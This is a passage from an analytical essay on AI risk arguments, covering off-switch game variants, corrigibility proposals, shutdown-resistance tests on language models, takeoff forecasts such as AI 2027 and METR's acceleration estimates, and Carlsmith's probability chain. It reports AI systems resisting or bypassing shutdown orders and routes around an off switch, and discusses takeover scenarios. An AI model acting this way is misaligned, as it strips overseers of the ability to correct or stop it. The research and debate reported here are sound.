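This changes what a confident robot will do when the stakes are unequal. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that an action is worth +10, but sees a 1 percent chance that it is worth −500. Acting is worth 4.9 on average. Waiting for a human to decide is worth about 8.4, if the human errs 10 percent of the time whether the action is good or bad. So the robot waits, even though the human is ten times as likely to be wrong. This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophes, but only if the robot recognises that the loss could happen and how bad it would be.

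### A robot with the wrong goal

The proof assumes that the robot really is trying to maximise the human's utility and has sensible beliefs about it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a person's goals by cooperating with them.)

In Carey's example, a safe plan is worth 1 to the human. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10 percent chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, so that the robot values the risky plan at either 2 or +54. A robot with this error prefers the risky plan in both cases, so it carries on even if the human orders it to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5,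 which is more than the robot can gain the rest of the time.

Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down when told to. The human can recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one anyway. This yields 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, it will take that route, and the losses return.

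Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have earned by continuing, a very small difference can determine its behaviour. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, and avoids the switch if it could gain slightly by using the switch's parts for something else.

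Carey does not estimate how likely such errors are. A flipped sign is an extreme case, though he argues that mistaken beliefs could cause similar problems. The objection is still serious, because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, and a switch that works only if the robot's goal is correct offers little protection against an incorrect goal. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify, in a robot with no incentive to remove it.

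### An AI that knows more than the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player know something the other doesn't.

In their File Deletion game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

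| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human must decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running the code on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The average payoff is 1. The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This gains 3 when legacy code runs on version 1.0 and changes nothing else, so the average rises to 7/4. The best AI for this human therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the human is rational and both want the same thing.

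Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an AI that always waits. If the human sees the full number, the best AI waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. If the AI can report everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again. If it can send only a limited set of messages, Garber and colleagues show that adding one more possible message can turn an AI that always waits into one that almost never does.

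In these games the human is better off when the AI defers less, so the result isn't in itself an example of losing control. But real overseers don't know whether an AI shares their goals. If a well-meaning AI would sometimes bypass them because it knows more, they can't treat every bypass as a sign of bad intentions, and an AI with bad intentions could claim the same reason.

### Why there is no guarantee

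*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make an AI stop deferring to a human. In its example, Rob, an AI assistant, thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob should book without asking. Neth can construct a similar example for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident that the booking is good for Alice.

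Neth grants that Rob is right to ignore unreliable answers if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was attractive because the robot would defer to humans and learn their values, so designers would not have to specify those values correctly. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about human values, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth and Carey found this weakness through different arguments, and I know of no variant that removes it entirely.

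Neth also questions whether Rob would want to learn at all. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead it. Exact revision is also too hard to compute in general, so a real machine would have to approximate it. A machine that assigns some probability to revising its beliefs badly can have reason to refuse information.

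Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves noted another gap in their game, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the stage at which the robot learns what the human likes. The human makes choices between pairs of options, such as two risotto recipes, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the human's utility from them. Then it acts, waits or does nothing. There are four cases:

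| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Waiting is as good as the best alternative | Waiting is best |
| Error-prone human | Waiting is never best | Waiting is best if the robot is uncertain enough |

In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only its best estimate never waited, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. The assumption is odd, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options the wrong choice is always the one with the lowest utility.

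Asking may also reduce the payoff by some amount c. Waiting in the first example is then worth 6 − c, so the robot waits only if c is below 4. A robot that is certain will never wait if asking reduces the payoff at all, even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice over many steps, with the AI deciding when to ask and the human deciding when to check. The AI in that game has no built-in uncertainty about human preferences and defers because it has learned from rewards when asking is worthwhile. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), both sides have private information, and asking and checking both reduce the payoff. If the AI asks about good and bad proposals alike, the human can't tell them apart and may shut down a good one.

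Other researchers want an AI to obey a shutdown order whether or not it is uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of environments. Corrigibility roughly means accepting correction and shutdown. The paper proposes separate rewards in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only once the safety requirements are met. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also give shutdown instructions absolute priority. They argue that whether someone wants a machine off depends on what they have just told it, so a person who says "shut down" prefers it to shut down.

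The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Thorstad replies that an agent might prefer to stay on in general and still prefer to stop once someone asks. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat the disgusting thing he has found on a walk but drops it when asked.

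An agent that gives obedience absolute priority over its task would abandon the task to make obedience even slightly more likely. Thorstad also warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can greatly reduce an agent's performance.

### A design argument

The off-switch game models how an agent would behave if it were built to a certain specification. It does not forecast what AI companies will build. Its main theorem applies only to an agent that wants nothing but to satisfy human preferences, has sensible beliefs about them and treats human decisions as evidence. Clark argues that agents have reason to resist human override, but limits this claim to agents that treat their goals as settled and see intervention as mere interference. The two arguments are compatible because they describe different kinds of agent.

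The game refutes the claim that every capable, goal-directed agent must resist shutdown, because it contains one that doesn't. This bears on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. But the game shows only that a safe specification exists on paper. It leaves open the engineering questions of how hard it is to build an agent that meets the specification and to know that one has succeeded.

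Neth and Carey show that deference can fail, but neither gives a probability that it will. Thorstad adds that showing agents sometimes resist shutdown isn't enough to support arguments for existential risk, which require agents to resist when continuing would lead to catastrophe. The robot in the game has the most reason to defer in those situations, provided it foresees the catastrophe. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, so deferring in nearly every case may not be enough.

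### Whether language models fit

The off-switch game describes today's language models only loosely. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the neural network design behind them, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. He assumes that they follow such a rule only for the sake of argument.

The training of language models looks more like the game. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict the choices, and use it to adjust the language model. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people usually have to pick one answer even when they can't compare the two, which makes them look more error-prone than they are. They also object that standard neural networks give a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, like the robot that never waits. Language models may still defer, though, because, as Turner pointed out,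 the reward used in training need not become the trained system's goal.

Shutdown tests have given mixed results. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it appeared in the system prompt than when it appeared in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence. An agent that treated instructions as evidence of what people want should, if anything, have resisted less when the instruction was in the system prompt.

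In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models more widely. They took records of coding work, inserted an order to stop partway through, and gave each model a way to check that the order came from its authorised operator. The models failed to comply in roughly 1 to 4 percent of 63,000 tests, depending on the source of the tasks. Some models nearly always stopped, while the highest failure rate for any model on one set of tasks was about 12 percent. Some models carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine.

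The reasons given in the models' responses were often that the order might not be real or that the task took priority. Doubting the order is consistent with the game, since a message from an impostor is not evidence of what the operator wants. Ignoring a confirmed order is harder to reconcile with the game, unless it results from a belief that the operator has made a mistake. But a stated reason may not be what caused the behaviour, and many responses included no reason.

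Biyani and colleagues varied the task and the order's wording and timing. A direct test of the game would vary how sure the model is that its action is good and how often its overseer is wrong. A model that behaved like the robot in the first example would wait for an overseer who is wrong 30 percent of the time and bypass one who is wrong half the time.

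## Forecasts of how fast AI will improve

The off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems take an AI system's abilities as given and don't predict when AI will have them. Growth forecasts estimate when AI will become capable enough to be dangerous, which is the subject of Carlsmith's first premise, and how quickly it will improve after that. The speed matters for his fifth premise, because people have less chance to correct a mistake if AI improves faster than they can study it. Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

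Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect it to come from AI that does AI research. Better AI would do more research, which would produce even better AI. This feedback loop can accelerate or slow down, and a short equation shows what determines which happens.

### The feedback equation

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling S lets a developer get the same results with half the computing power. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. The economist Charles Jones devised a model of scientific progress that forecasters have borrowed:

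dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, R/S^β. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good needs twice the effort to keep the same growth rate.

If people do all the research and their effort grows at a steady rate g, software growth settles at g/β. If the developer suddenly doubles its effort, software improves twice as fast at first, but the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner and growth drifts back to g/β. With β = 0.5, software ends up four times as good as it would otherwise have been.

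If AI supplies the research effort, then R = a × S^α, where a is a constant and α measures how strongly better software increases the amount of research done, after allowing for bottlenecks such as the supply of chips for experiments. The growth rate of S becomes a × S^(α − β). Each doubling of S multiplies that rate by 2^(α − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the last.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, returns outrun the rising difficulty, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If we swap the two values, each takes 1.15 times as long. With a first doubling of six months, the consequences are:

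| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times better) | Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000 times better) | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | Never complete |
| 1.15 | 10 years | 50 years | Never complete |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point, perhaps because software reaches a physical limit, but we can't work out from the equation where that point is. In the last row, software keeps improving forever, but the twentieth doubling alone takes seven years. Runaway growth therefore depends on whether α is larger than β, and the only difference between the two rows is that the values of α and β, 0.3 and 0.5, are swapped.

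The equation so far holds computing power fixed, but developers have been adding chips quickly. Let C be computing power and let R = a × S^α × C^ζ, where ζ measures how much extra computing power helps research. If α is smaller than β, software's growth rate settles at ζ/(β − α) times that of C, compared with ζ/β times without AI's help. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the feedback makes long-run growth 2.5 times as fast. AI can therefore greatly speed up research even if the feedback never causes runaway growth, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

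### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff. In its scenario, AI automates coding at a leading company and then reaches superintelligence, both during 2027.

One of the models behind it extrapolated the time horizons of AI systems, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The forecasters guessed how long the horizon would have to be for an AI to outdo a company's best programmers, then calculated when the trend would reach that length. The horizon doubled at a steady pace in some simulations, while in others each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, as in the runaway row of the table.

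titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, took the model apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One objection was to the choice of an accelerating curve, which reaches infinity on a date that hardly depends on how capable AI is today. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the programmers' work requires a horizon of one working month. An AI with a 15-minute horizon gets there in about 28 months. An AI with a one-second horizon, which can do almost nothing useful, gets there in about 39.

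titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly. And every accelerating simulation used the same 10 percent figure, so the spread of forecast dates left out the uncertainty about one of the numbers that mattered most.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but kept the accelerating curve. They reason that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must reach infinity by the time such an AI arrives. This shows that the horizon will accelerate at some point if such an AI is ever built, but it doesn't establish the assumptions titotal had attacked, which were that the acceleration has already begun and that 10 percent is the right figure.

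They also defended modelling in general, because a model lets other people see which assumptions produce a forecast. titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to people basing major decisions on them.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier models with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages.

The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but against effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) instead of time. The trend can therefore slow if the supply of chips or researchers grows more slowly, and speed up as AI helps with the research.

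The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. To reach that point, AI needs research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The third stage runs from that point to superintelligence.

Research taste has its own stage because automated coding eventually stops helping much. A company with unlimited programmers still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep the loop going without extra chips. The forecasters therefore ask whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With the AI 2027 model's central values, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's central case, each takes 1.2 times as long, so the loop slows.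 But the loop speeds up in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent it does so at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

Measurements support only some of the parameter values. METR's tests supply the past trend in horizons, and the forecasters estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. They guessed many of the rest, including the horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo wondered whether a month would be enough, at an 80 percent success rate, or whether it should be 100 years. If horizons double every four months, AI would reach the 100-year horizon almost three and a half years after the one-month horizon.

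The shape of the trend matters even more. Changing it from accelerating to steady, with Kokotajlo's other settings fixed, moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved the median arrival date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2085. He also raised from 43 to 60 percent the chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take under three years, because the model leaves out what AI might do for chip production and the wider economy.

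### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to the trend in time horizons. He calculated that the parameter for whether that trend accelerates could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and its core is the feedback equation with one addition:

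dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles effective labour, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. In this version, α measures the returns to labour.

The automated share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100 percent. Kwa estimated it at 25 to 50 percent in January 2026. He guessed that getting from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, a wide range that reflects how little is known about this.

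Kwa chose several assumptions to be conservative, and his parameter ranges rule out a runaway loop. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, its boost to research grows as S raised to a power of at most about 0.23, while the difficulty of research grows as S to a power of at least 0.3. So if the supply of chips and people stopped growing, each doubling of software efficiency would take longer than the last.

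Even so, AI automates 99 percent of AI research by 2032 in the median simulation. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. If going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes 20 times as much effective compute, going from 50 to 99 percent takes about a million times as much. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Even if that growth doesn't accelerate, a millionfold increase takes a little over five years.

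Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both put the automation of AI research around the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher was 2031 when the AI Futures Model came out. Both models depend heavily on how growth in effective compute translates into the automation of real work. Kwa concludes that the larger model's findings hold in his simpler one. This is a useful robustness check because it shows that a forecast of the early 2030s does not depend on an accelerating time horizon or superhuman research taste. But Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, and the two share assumptions about how fast chips and software improve, so their agreement is not evidence for those assumptions.

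We can learn little about takeoff from Kwa's model, because it leaves out the superhuman research taste that drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model. Kwa thinks his model probably can't be tested against earlier data, because hardly any AI research was automated before 2025.

His one strong claim is that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His own model gives a later date only if automation is slow and new ideas quickly become harder to find. The claim is conditional, and someone who expects chip supplies or investment to stall is rejecting the condition that progress continues.

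### How the forecasts changed

There is now a little evidence on how accurate these forecasts are. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. With more data, they raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026. At 65 percent, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

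The move to the AI Futures Model had already lengthened the forecasts by much more than that, putting full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Changes to the model accounted for more of this delay than new evidence did. The largest change, which added about two years, was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate all coding. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. It in effect left out β, which in the feedback equation makes the speedup from a one-off boost to effort fade as ideas get harder to find.

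Forecasts then shortened. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and conceded that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew how long a time horizon the automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

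The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen people there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

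Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report this failure themselves in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

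They support these dates with several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. They also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

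That last method deserves less weight than the others. If an observation is very unlikely under a model, the model may have the wrong form, in which case the few simulations that match the observation aren't a good guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion about where it was.

Within about nineteen months, the group's central dates moved from around 2027 to the early 2030s and back. These revisions came largely from changing the model's form and from one report about one company. Honest forecasters do revise in both directions as evidence arrives, and Lifland's wide range from December included 2027. But with this much uncertainty about the model's form, a median date from such a model could easily be wrong by several years in either direction.

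### How strong the evidence of acceleration is

The figure of 1.9 is larger than it looks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) Progress comes from both better software and more computing power, so for software alone to double the total pace, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for the uncertainties, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

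Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement over time, and Cotra's final estimate is roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but this may be too high, since an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

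The underlying measurement is uncertain too. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and reasonable changes to the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI were still responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI would have contributed a speedup of about 1.24. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

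Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted those fields, where a computer can check the answers, and a new training method can raise scores there even if AI did none of the research. METR had stronger evidence that AI was responsible, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could disclose its main conclusions and that they rested on redacted material. Outsiders still can't check the inference, so the report falls well short of the openness Cowen admired in climate models.

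METR's other November study, on time horizons, added tasks that take people far longer than those in METR's original set, along with more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On the original tasks, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had listed a marked slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as one way that such fast growth might not lead to human-level AI this decade, but no such slowdown had happened by November.

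Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These skills resemble research taste, which matters most for a runaway loop in the AI Futures Model. The longest and cleanest trend therefore measures a different ability from the one a fast takeoff depends on.

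*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long people take on each task to the analysis of the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but with a doubling time of four months, that would move a forecast date by about five months.

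The discrepancy is larger for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay would grow too. This is a strong objection to using the METR chart to predict dates, but a weaker one to the November forecasts, which are based mainly on how fast a company's models are improving.

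Some well-informed people, including the researcher Ege Erdil, expect a much longer wait. Erdil has long argued that the computing power available for experiments will limit what extra research labour can achieve, which amounts to expecting a low α in the feedback equation.

The next year or so will help to show which of these views is more accurate, though perhaps only modestly. Suppose we take 50 percent as the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give for expert-beating AI before 2028, and a more sceptical forecaster gives it 20 percent. If such an AI arrives by then, the evidence will favour Lifland and colleagues by 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the sceptic by only 1.6 to 1.

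### What a correct forecast would leave open

If Lifland and colleagues turn out to be right about every date, Carlsmith's first premise would be close to settled, because AI that outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task would almost certainly include systems of the kind he describes. We still wouldn't know what those systems were trying to do, because the variables in these models are quantities such as computing power, labour and software efficiency, and none of them represents a goal. Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but the AI Futures Model neither contains nor supports that judgement.

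*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge when the leading company finds evidence that its most advanced AI is working against it. In one, the company continues and AI takes over; in the other, it slows down and rebuilds its systems, and people stay in control. The forecast of capabilities before they diverge is equally compatible with both endings.

The speed of improvement affects how hard it is to keep control of AI. Suppose a safety review takes six months. In the runaway row of the earlier table, software becomes twice as good during a review that begins at the start. It becomes nearly 40 times as good during a review that begins after ten doublings, so the findings describe a system that the developer has already replaced. In the slowing row, software improves by only about 20 percent during a review that begins after ten doublings.

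Whether the reviewers fall behind also depends on factors the equation leaves out. Developers could pause during a review, though most of these forecasts explicitly assume that nobody deliberately slows down. AI that speeds up capabilities research might also speed up safety research, if companies use it for that. Some simulations of the contest for control try to compare how fast people lose control with how fast they can respond.

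METR distinguished speed from danger in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

A slow takeoff would not rule out takeover. If full automation does not arrive until 2040, people will have more than a decade longer to learn how to give AI systems the right goals and to notice when they have failed. They might still fail, and over those years they could become more dependent on a system with a bad goal.

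## Probability estimates built from chains of premises

A growth forecast can give a date for powerful AI, but not the probability that such AI takes over. For that, someone has to put a number on each of the remaining steps. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for all six of his premises. Each number is the probability that a premise is true by 2070 if all the earlier ones are, so their product is the probability that all six are true:

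P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | If 15 points lower | If 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 65% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 65% | 95% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 25% | 55% |
| 4. Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | 50% | 80% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 25% | 55% |
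| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | | 5.1% | 1.0% | 17.5% |

Takeover itself comes at premise 5, so these numbers give it a probability of 5.4 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his total for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises.

The two 40% estimates, for alignment and disempowerment, lower the product the most. On alignment, Carlsmith reasoned that a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems before anyone deployed it, though he expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build. On disempowerment, he thought recovery was possible after the damage in premise 4.

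The last two columns of the table show how sensitive the result is to the probabilities assigned to the premises. Someone 15 percentage points more sceptical than Carlsmith about each of the first five premises would get 1 percent, and someone 15 points more worried would get 17.5 percent. Their answers differ by a factor of about 18, although neither disagrees much with Carlsmith on any single premise. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

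When Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10 percent in May 2022, he gave only the new overall figure, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Raising alignment difficulty from 40 to 80 percent would be enough to produce the increase, but so would small increases to several premises.

The chain also shows how much a growth forecast can contribute to the estimate. If premise 1 were certain, Carlsmith's other numbers would give 7.9 percent. But those numbers should probably change too, because he considered fifty years a long time to make progress on alignment, and most of that time is gone if dangerous systems arrive in 2028. Raising premise 3 to 60 percent as well would give about 12 percent.

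### An adjustable version of the chain

Martin, Chrisman and Englander turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive diagram in the modelling program Analytica. Arrows show which quantities affect which others. Each premise has a slider, and moving it changes the probability at every later stage. Users can also load the answers of researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. The median of the reviewers' overall estimates is about 9 percent, though a few reviewers left some answers blank because they didn't accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

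A second branch of the diagram contains more general considerations, such as how often past predictions of human extinction have been wrong. Users decide how strongly these considerations point towards catastrophe and how much weight to give them relative to the chain of premises. Forecasters often silently discount an argument's conclusion because similar arguments tend to fail, and this weighting makes the discount explicit. But the weights are judgements, and the program can't determine what they should be.

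The modellers hoped the diagram would help opponents find out where they disagree. They had seen this work in California, where 22 organisations were deadlocked over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Once the organisations had a shared model to argue about, 20 of them backed the same plan. But people could measure a platform's costs and fish populations, which could settle some of those disputes. The AI diagram can show two people that they disagree about premise 5 without giving them any way to resolve the disagreement.

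Adjusting the sliders also doesn't address structural uncertainty, because the form of the chain stays the same. Premise 3, for example, can be true even if some careful developers build safe systems. Anyone estimating premises 4 and 5 therefore has to average over futures in which safe AI helps people defend themselves and futures in which it doesn't, and a single slider doesn't show that calculation.

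### Why a mean and a median disagree

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* keeps Carlsmith's structure but replaces each single number with a spread of values. It was written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the probability of catastrophe, given advanced AI, at 15 percent. The fund had said that an estimate as low as 3 percent would change its plans considerably.

A survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, used questions based on Carlsmith's premises. Unlike Carlsmith's premises, the questions assumed that advanced AI would be invented and left out catastrophes that people cause deliberately. Multiplying the average answers gives a probability of 18.7 percent. A computer then picked a respondent at random, separately for each question, and multiplied the chosen answers together, repeating this 5,000 times.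 About half of the products were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. Their geometric mean, which averages numbers by multiplying them and taking a root, was 1.6 percent.

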